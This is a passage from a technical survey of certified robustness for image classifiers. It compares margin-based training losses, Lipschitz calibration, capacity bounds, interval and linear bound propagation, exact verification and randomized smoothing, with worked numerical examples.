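At L = 1 the problem is the reverse. The required margin is only 0.20, and a correct class that leads nine rivals by that much has a probability of 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when all the scores are equal. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the network to widen the margin on a certified image almost as strongly as to correct a mistake. The network reached 55.9 per cent certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 63.1 per cent.

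### From certified accuracy to the hinge loss

The correct label is known during training, so let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. M is negative if the network misclassifies the image. By the certificate formula, an image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε when M is greater than √2 Lε, so certified accuracy is the share of images for which

M > √2 Lε.

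Gradient descent cannot maximise this share directly. A very small change in the weights usually leaves the number of certified images the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The hinge loss replaces the count with each image's shortfall:

max(0, √2 Lε − M).

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives the cat photograph scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and −0.5 for "horse", the margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.212. A target radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.599, so the hinge loss is 0.299. The loss falls steadily as the margin grows and reaches zero at 0.599. Increasing the margin further does not reduce the loss, so training does not push for a buffer for new images, whose margins may be smaller.

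### An offset and a temperature

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a smooth loss of this kind, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature. With two classes, the loss is

t ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes a hinge loss with its threshold at m. A common choice for m is therefore √2 Lε, the margin needed for the target radius. When an image's margin M is far below m, the loss decreases by almost one unit for each unit of extra margin. This rate is one half at M = m and falls gradually toward zero beyond it. A higher temperature t makes the rate fall more slowly, so training continues to enlarge margins that already meet the target. This raises certified accuracy at large radii but reduces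 clean accuracy further.

### GloRo and its abstain class

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the certificate into the classifier. GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, meaning "not certified". If the network's whole score vector has Lipschitz bound L, the score of ⊥ is the second-highest score among the original classes plus √2 Lε. If ⊥ does not have the highest score, the original prediction is robust within ε.

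In the example, ⊥ scores 1.8 + 0.599 = 2.399, which is higher than the score for "cat", so the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥, which is never the correct label. Adding ⊥ lowers the probability of "cat" from 55 to 32 per cent, so the loss stays high until the network is both correct and certified, and then continues to fall slowly.

The score of ⊥ also contains the Lipschitz bound L, so training can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by raising the margin. This lets GloRo train networks whose layers are not orthogonal. LiResNet uses the same approach.

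GloRo uses one global Lipschitz bound for all inputs, although a local bound can be smaller. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not reduce certified accuracy. If local bounds certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them with its global constant. This classifier's score grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary. They caution that training may not find such a network, and that a loose estimate of its global constant could still prevent certification.

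### EMMA and its separate offsets

The score of ⊥ depends on only one rival class at a time. This becomes a problem when there are many classes, because training may lower one rival's score only for another to take its place. Hu and colleagues measured how often the strongest rival changed from one pass through the training data to the next. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it changed for more than 30 per cent of images during the first 100 passes, compared with about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

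Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), raises the score of every rival before computing cross-entropy. For each rival i, it divides the correct class's lead by K, a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. This gives the radius currently certified against that rival. EMMA limits the radius to the range from 0 to ε, multiplies it by K and adds the result to the rival's score. The effect depends on the current lead:

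- If the rival is ahead, EMMA adds nothing, and the loss works like ordinary cross-entropy to correct the mistake.
- If the correct class leads by less than the target, EMMA raises the rival to an exact tie.
- If the lead exceeds the target, EMMA adds the full offset for ε. The rival stays behind, and the loss fades as the lead grows.

With K = √2, "dog" in the example gets an offset of 0.3, which ties it with "cat" at 2.1. "Horse" is far enough behind to get the full 0.599. During backpropagation, the program treats the limited radius as a constant. Otherwise the raised score of "dog" would always equal the score of "cat", and the original score of "dog" would not affect the gradient.

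Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with a version of GloRo's loss with separate terms for accuracy and robustness. On LiResNet, EMMA raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.2 to 66.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 37.3 to 37.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 28.8 to 30.3 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain grew with the number of classes, as their explanation predicts.

### Logit annealing

Some earlier networks subtracted a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy, which rewards larger margins without limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* argues that this wastes a Lipschitz-constrained network's limited capacity on images that are already easy to certify. The paper's logit-annealing loss starts from cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

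−t (1 − p)^β ln p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. BRONet uses an offset of 2, a temperature of 0.75 and β = 5. For the cat photograph, the calculation is:

1. Subtracting the offset from the score of "cat" gives scores of 0.1, 1.8 and −0.5.
2. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.133, 2.4 and −0.667.
3. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.090.
4. Cross-entropy with the offset and temperature is −0.75 × ln 0.090 = 1.81.
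5. The annealing factor is (1 − 0.090)⁵ = 0.62, so the logit-annealing loss is 1.13.

If "cat" scored 3.8 instead, the margin would be 2 and p would be 0.489. With the offset and temperature alone, the loss would be 0.54. The annealing factor of 0.035 would reduce it to 0.019.

The table shows how fast each loss falls as the score of "cat" rises, with the other two scores fixed. For a target of 108/255, a margin of 0.3 is too small, 0.6 is just enough and 2.0 is more than needed. Changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

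| Loss | Margin 0.3 | Margin 0.6 | Margin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset 2, temperature 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GloRo | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| EMMA | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Logit annealing | 1.24 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

With the offset and temperature alone, an excessive margin has more than half the influence of a small one, and adding logit annealing reduces that fraction to about one sixteenth. Unlike the hinge loss, annealing still rewards margins somewhat above the target.

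The BRONet paper also argues theoretically that Lipschitz-constrained networks cannot have large margins on every image. Its theorem limits a network's ability to fit random labels to L times the average length of an input, divided by a chosen margin. A grey CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7. With an average length near that, and L and the margin both equal to 1, the limit would be about 28 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not meaningfully restrict such a network. The measured margins are better evidence. No CIFAR-100 training image had a margin above 2.0, even with a stronger reward for large margins.

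In a small network with BRO layers trained on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 62.1 to 63.4 per cent at radius 36/255 and from 29.2 to 32.6 per cent at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5 to 76.9 per cent. Much of this gain may come from the loss's offset and temperature, since changing β from 1 to 7 in a similar network on CIFAR-100 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by only about 0.2 points and reduced it at 108/255 from 17.2 to 16.1 per cent. In the larger version of BRONet, logit annealing raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy by 0.4 points at the smallest radius and lowered it by 0.5 points at the largest.

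### Trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy

Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by a temperature t gives a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1/t. Training at a low temperature is therefore equivalent to training with a large L. Chiron and colleagues varied L directly. Their results on CIFAR-10 show how this setting trades one kind of accuracy for another:

| L | Equivalent temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Calibration error |
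|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |

As the Lipschitz constant L increases from 4, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. Both are lower at L = 1 than at L = 4, so a tighter constraint does not always make a network more robust. The temperature affects this trade-off only during training, because rescaling the scores after training leaves every certified radius unchanged.

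The target radius also affects which network looks best. In the BRONet paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, a large AOL network had 71.6 per cent clean accuracy, about ten points below BRONet. It certified fewer images than BRONet at 36/255 (64.0 against 70.6 per cent) but more at 108/255 (49.0 against 42.5 per cent). The networks also use different layers and training settings, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

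The last column of the table shows calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, for example, should be correct 80 per cent of the time. The network was underconfident by 23 percentage points at L = 1, because its scores could not differ enough, and overconfident at L = 128.

Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) uses calibration to choose L automatically:

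1. It sets aside 10 per cent of the training images.
2. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature T that makes the probabilities fit the labels of the reserved images best. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.
3. It replaces L with L/T. If L is 40 and T is 1.25, for example, the next value of L is 32.
4. When L stops changing, it fixes L and trains for another 100 passes with the reserved images included.

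On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to results within 3 per cent of each other. Calibrating a finished 1-Lipschitz network gave a best rescaling of only about 1.85, because a network trained under a tight constraint learns a different and less accurate function.

With no offset in the loss, LiST achieved a clean accuracy of 86.6 per cent and a calibration error of 0.8 per cent. Chiron and colleagues report two different figures for its certified accuracy: 34.5 per cent in their main comparison and 25.8 per cent in a separate experiment with the same final L. An offset of 3 gave 76.9 per cent clean accuracy, 63.1 per cent certified accuracy and a calibration error of 1.2 per cent. The network with L fixed at 4 had similar clean and certified accuracy, but its calibration error was more than ten times as large.

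LiST therefore mainly improves calibration and removes the search over L, while the offset controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Chiron and colleagues have not proved that only one value of L gives a calibrated network. The value of L also changes with the architecture, data and optimizer. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 5.2.

### Network capacity and the law of robustness

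A good loss can't make up for a network that is too small to fit the data smoothly. The law of robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021, describes this limit for a model with p parameters trained on n examples with d input values each. It relies on these assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions.
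- The labels contain noise, so no model in the family can reduce its expected loss below some positive level.
- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, which stay within a bounded range.
- The model fits the training data better than the noise level allows on new data, so it has partly memorised the noise.

Under these assumptions, the model's Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of the order of √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

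The proof uses isoperimetry, which makes an L-Lipschitz function nearly constant, so the chance that any one such function matches the noise in n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 input dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √3,072, or about 55, times as high for a network with one parameter per training image as for one with 154 million parameters. The law's constants are unknown for real photographs, so it does not give an exact size for a robust CIFAR-10 network.

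The original law concerns the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which depends on their scale as well as on the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on scale by measuring robustness by class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

Their theorem covers a finite family F of two-class classifiers, with ln|F| at least n. It assumes bounded inputs that satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, and some mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the class regions. Every classifier in the family has an error rate of at least R on new data, where R is at least some positive number η, and n is large enough relative to η. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is at most R − η then has a class stability below the larger of

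(3K/η) √(c ln|F| / (nd)) and √((8c/d) ln(6K/η)),

where K is a fixed constant. For a family with p parameters, approximated by a fine grid of settings, ln|F| is roughly proportional to p. If p is close to n, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Combining a good fit with a class stability that does not shrink in this way requires about nd parameters.

A second version of the theorem covers infinite families of classifiers that predict the sign of a score g. It requires g to be Lipschitz in both the inputs and the parameters, and limits the average of |g(x)|/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. For a two-class network, this is the average certified radius, so the theorem applies directly to Lipschitz certificates. Its bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

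von Berg and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly. Class stability rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy. They estimated it with attacks, which can miss the nearest boundary and so overstate the distance. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also had a test accuracy of only about 50 per cent.

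Both laws give necessary conditions, so a large network is not automatically robust. They also apply only to models that fit their training data very closely. In their later study of training recipes, Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. The laws therefore help explain why a small network cannot fit the data perfectly with large certified radii, but they do not predict how much certified accuracy a larger network will gain.

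Certified accuracy depends on how parameters are added to a network. Hu and colleagues found little benefit from more than about a dozen LiResNet convolution blocks. Adding eight fully connected layers near the end of the network raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 70.0 to 73.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 41.5 to 43.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. Sixteen layers added less than half a point more. Making the eight added layers and the neck orthogonal with the Cholesky method raised certified accuracy to 75.6 and 46.5 per cent, respectively.

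### Generated training images

More training data can help even when the network stays the same. Researchers train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, on the original training set and use it to generate extra labelled examples. Hu and colleagues tested different mixtures with the same architecture. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
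|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The best mixture added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, somewhat more than the gain of up to 8 points that Brau and colleagues cite. In the BRONet paper's results, LiResNet gained 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 with 4 million generated images, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 with 1 million, and 3.1 on ImageNet with 2 million.

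Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to generated images being easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz-constrained network uses much of its capacity on outliers and on images close to the boundary between classes. Adding easier images reduces the share of these hard cases, so the network can devote more capacity to a smooth boundary. As evidence, they note that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. The experiment does not separate the effect of easier images from the effect of more images.

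The pipeline also uses some outside data indirectly, through a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. Hu and colleagues used this classifier to discard the 20 per cent of generated images that matched their intended labels worst. This filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, where the generator produced more mismatches.

Certified accuracy grows slowly with the amount of data. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings. At that rate, LiResNet would have gained about 32 points and exceeded 100 per cent. It actually gained 8.3 points, about what tripling the training set would add at the same rate.

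## Certifying by bounding outputs and by adding random noise

A Lipschitz constant applies to every input, and it is small only in networks built or trained to keep it small. Other certified defences don't use this constant. Bound propagation tracks the set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits on the resulting scores. Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

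### Interval bound propagation

In the maximum norm, the permitted versions of an image form a box. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe each range by its centre and half-width. A linear layer Wx + b turns the centres μ into Wμ + b and the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the method applies it to both limits.

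Take the input (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, and a layer with two units:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the predicted class lead its only rival by a₁ − a₂ − 0.5. At the input itself, the units give 0.9 and 0.1, so the lead is 0.3. The program then pushes the box through the layer:

1. The input box has x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Before the ReLUs, the units have centres 0.9 and 0.1 and half-widths of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their ranges are 0.7 to 1.1 and −0.1 to 0.3.
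3. ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to 0 to 0.3.
4. The lead is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1.

A negative bound proves nothing, so the verifier returns "unknown", even though the prediction is robust, with a smallest lead of 0.1. The bound is too low because the verifier computes a separate range for each unit, ignoring that they share inputs. It allows a₁ to be 0.7 while a₂ is 0.3, but a₁ reaches 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and a₂ reaches 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6.

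Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose two class scores are 2a₁ and a₁, where a₁ is between 0.7 and 1.1. Bounding the scores separately guarantees a lead of 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3, but their difference simplifies to a₁, so merging guarantees a lead of 0.7.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose a layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with biases large enough to keep both ReLUs on. Its matrix is orthogonal, and two such layers return the original values plus a constant. But each layer multiplies the computed interval half-widths by √2. A half-width of 0.1 becomes 0.2 after two layers, 3.2 after ten and 102 after twenty, although the true half-width at each of these depths is still 0.1. With n units, an orthogonal layer can multiply the half-widths by as much as √n. The layers that give the tightest Lipschitz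 certificates can therefore give very loose interval bounds.

### Linear relaxations

A ReLU unit is unstable if its input range includes both negative and positive numbers. The second unit in the example is unstable because its input runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Interval bounds allow any combination of input and output in a rectangle of area 0.12. The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's bent line over this range is a triangle of area 0.015. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also compares the looser rectangle with the tighter convex region.

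The top edge of the triangle gives a linear limit on the unit's output:

a₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).

The first unit is always on, so a₁ equals x₁ + x₂. Substituting both into the lead gives

lead ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. This is positive, so the prediction is certified. The linear bound is tighter than the interval bound because it still contains x₁ and x₂, so the effects of the two units can partly cancel.

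CROWN (2018) applies this idea to whole networks. It places one line above and one below each unstable ReLU, then substitutes these lines backwards from the score difference to the input. The unit's range fixes the upper line, but the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the lower lines' slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reached a similar bound through linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Bounding each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the smallest lead into a linear program, but this program is slow to solve for a large network. Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original. Gowal and colleagues explain that Wong and Kolter fix a dual solution in advance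 instead of searching for the best one.

These bounds also loosen with depth, though more slowly than interval bounds. Overestimated ranges in early layers make more of the later units look unstable and enlarge their triangles.

### Exact verification

Suppose the lead in the example were a₁ − a₂ − 0.57. Its smallest value would be 0.03, but the linear bound would be −0.02, which is too low to certify the prediction. Branch and bound settles such cases by splitting the problem:

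1. It picks an unstable unit and divides the inputs into those that turn it on and those that turn it off. Within each part the unit is linear, so it needs no relaxation.
2. It bounds the lead in each part. If the second unit is on, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.03. If it is off, the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.13.
3. Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is robust. If one part were still undecided, the method would split another unit there. An input with a negative lead would be a counterexample and end the search.

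Splitting on k unstable units can produce 2ᵏ parts, but good bounds settle many of them early, so the search usually visits only a fraction.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, because a ReLU network can encode satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) checks the condition "A or B or not C" by outputting 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. Further units detect inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input passes all these checks could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

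The annual competition for verifiers uses networks of this kind to test programs on problems with known answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 97 per cent of the winner's score. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code.

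The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of problems. Each problem asks whether one network satisfies one property within a time limit.

| Problem set | Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two ResNets with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 127 | 33 | 40 |
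| Tiny-ImageNet | A ResNet with 17 convolutional layers | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging certified training | Six convolutional networks trained for certification | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | An ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of the two ResNet sets removed images that a basic version of CROWN could certify, and the certified-training set deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the size of the network suggests, because some of its properties allow only one pixel to change.

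Results on complete test sets are more representative. To choose the certified-training problems, the organisers had run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5 per cent) undecided, and 14.3 per cent of those for the hardest network.

Undecided images can distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the network that was hardest to verify had a certified accuracy of 60.3 per cent, while a narrower version had 66.0 per cent, with 6.6 per cent of images undecided. The wider network might be more robust than the narrower one if most of its undecided images are robust.

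### Training with interval bounds

Interval bounds are usually far too loose to certify an ordinary network, but training can make them tight. Gowal and colleagues compute the worst scores that the bounds allow, using the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for its rivals. They then apply cross-entropy to these scores as well as to the ordinary ones:

loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

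Suppose the cat photograph's scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and −0.5 for "horse", and each can move by 0.4 to 0.5 within the box. In the worst case, the "cat" score falls to 1.7 while "dog" rises to 2.3 and "horse" to 0. The ordinary loss is 0.60 and the worst-case loss is 1.10. With κ = ½, the training loss is their average, 0.85. Training can reduce it by separating the classes or by choosing weights that keep the ranges narrow.

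Using the full worst-case loss from the start would let the loose bounds dominate training and make it unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. They also found that training with a larger ε than the one used for testing could improve robustness on new images.

To measure how tight the bounds became, they compared the resulting error rates with those from a much slower exact solver. An image counts as an error here if the method cannot certify the correct answer.

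| Data and epsilon | Error by interval bounds | Error by exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

At the larger epsilon for each data set, the simple method certifies almost every input that the solver certifies. Training against the product bound on the Lipschitz constant similarly tightens that bound.

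Interval bounds also take little computation, about as much as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with a version of Wong and Kolter's method.

Methods based on interval bounds currently give the best certified results in the maximum norm, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). This is partly because the set of permitted inputs in this norm is already a box, so the method starts with no error. A Euclidean Lipschitz certificate has to cover the box's corners, which for a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255 are about four times as far from the image as the largest radius usually tested in the Euclidean norm. The advantage reverses in the Euclidean norm,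 because a box around the ball of permitted inputs also contains corners that the attacker cannot reach.

Interval bounds beat tighter linear relaxations in training. Gowal and colleagues argue this is because the more sophisticated bounds often lead to difficult optimisation problems and take too much computation for large networks. Interval bounds are fast to compute, which allows larger networks and a more thorough search for good training settings, and the network can adapt to make them tighter.

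The drawback is low clean accuracy. Narrow ranges require small weights and few unstable units, which limits what the network can learn. Later methods relax this pressure:

- **CROWN-IBP** uses interval bounds for the inner layers and CROWN for the final scores. During training it can shift gradually to interval bounds alone.
- **SABR** runs an attack to find a damaging point in the permitted box, then propagates a smaller box around that point. This underestimates the worst case, so it cannot provide a certificate itself.
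- **MTL-IBP** adds a weighted interval-bound loss to the loss on an adversarial example.

SABR and MTL-IBP can use unsound or partly unsound training objectives because certification happens after training, when a sound verifier, often using branch and bound, checks the network.

Kaulen and colleagues found that these methods have improved on older ones less than reported, especially at larger radii. Earlier papers usually compared one setting of each method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. Better tuning often beat the published results. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was the priority.

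### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, whereas exact verifiers and bound propagation have to analyse every layer. It turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. Given an image, g returns the class that f predicts most often across copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value.

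Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard certificate. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in the Euclidean norm can change g's prediction. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

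A network can resist random noise and still have adversarial examples close by, as Sutton and colleagues showed. The certificate is consistent with this because it applies to g, not f. The prediction of g is a vote over a cloud of noisy copies of the input. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, or 43 times the certified radius. After a small perturbation, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

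With two classes, the proof works as follows:

1. An attacker adds δ to the image, which shifts the whole cloud by δ. The only known fact about f is that it returns class A on a share p_A of the original cloud.
2. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the base classifier that would lose the most votes. It has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. For this classifier, the share of votes for A after the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
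4. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the vote for A to about 75 per cent at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50 per cent. Since f could be the flat classifier in step 2, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The certified set is exactly a Euclidean ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only about 3/255.

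### Sampling and the chance of error

There is no practical way to compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p for its true share. The chance α that the limit is too high is at most 0.001.
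4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 4 assumes that all the other votes could go to a single rival, so it replaces p_B with 1 − p.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate gets 90 per cent of the votes. With 100,000 samples, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With only 100 samples, the limit falls to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

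The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. These limits apply even if f returns the same class for every image, in which case the true radius is infinite.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4 per cent with 1,000 samples and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to abstain, even within the certified radius, by finding a perturbation that makes the vote nearly equal.

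Hu and colleagues object that the method is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it has a small chance, α, of issuing a false certificate, and that lowering α requires many more samples. An α of 0.001 does allow up to ten false certificates in 10,000 images on average, with no indication of which ones. But a lower α need not take many more samples. In the example with 90 per cent of the votes, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. The number of forward passes is a more serious limitation for a system that needs a certificate with each prediction.

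### Base classifiers and denoisers

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a classifier that fails on noisy images produces a wrong or nearly even vote. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the noise level that g uses. More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the image. Their ImageNet classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67 per cent at σ = 0.25, 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.

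Adversarial training can also help. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attack the smoothed classifier by averaging the base classifier's probabilities over several noisy copies of the input before computing the gradient. They then train the base classifier on noisy versions of the resulting adversarial examples. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43 to 58 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training did noticeably worse because it attacks the base classifier instead of the smoothed one. The method only improves the base classifier's votes, so the proof and the sampling procedure stay the same.

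Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image, and then through an ordinary pretrained classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together are another base classifier. The certificate holds even with a poor denoiser, although its radius is smaller.

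At first, researchers still had to train the denoiser. Diffusion models made that training unnecessary too, because they have already learned to turn noise into images. The program starts at the stage of the diffusion process that matches σ. Running all the remaining stages for each of 100,000 copies would take too long, so a common version removes the noise in a single step. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that smoothing has achieved state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf diffusion models.

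### The smoothed classifier as a Lipschitz function

Smoothing seems unrelated to Lipschitz networks, but Salman and colleagues derived Cohen's radius from a Lipschitz constant. Let s(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to some class. They prove that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The proof bounds how fast this transformed score can change:

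1. Measure each copy's noise along some direction u, in units of σ. The slope of s in that direction is 1/σ times the average of this component over all copies, counting it as zero for copies that f assigns to another class.
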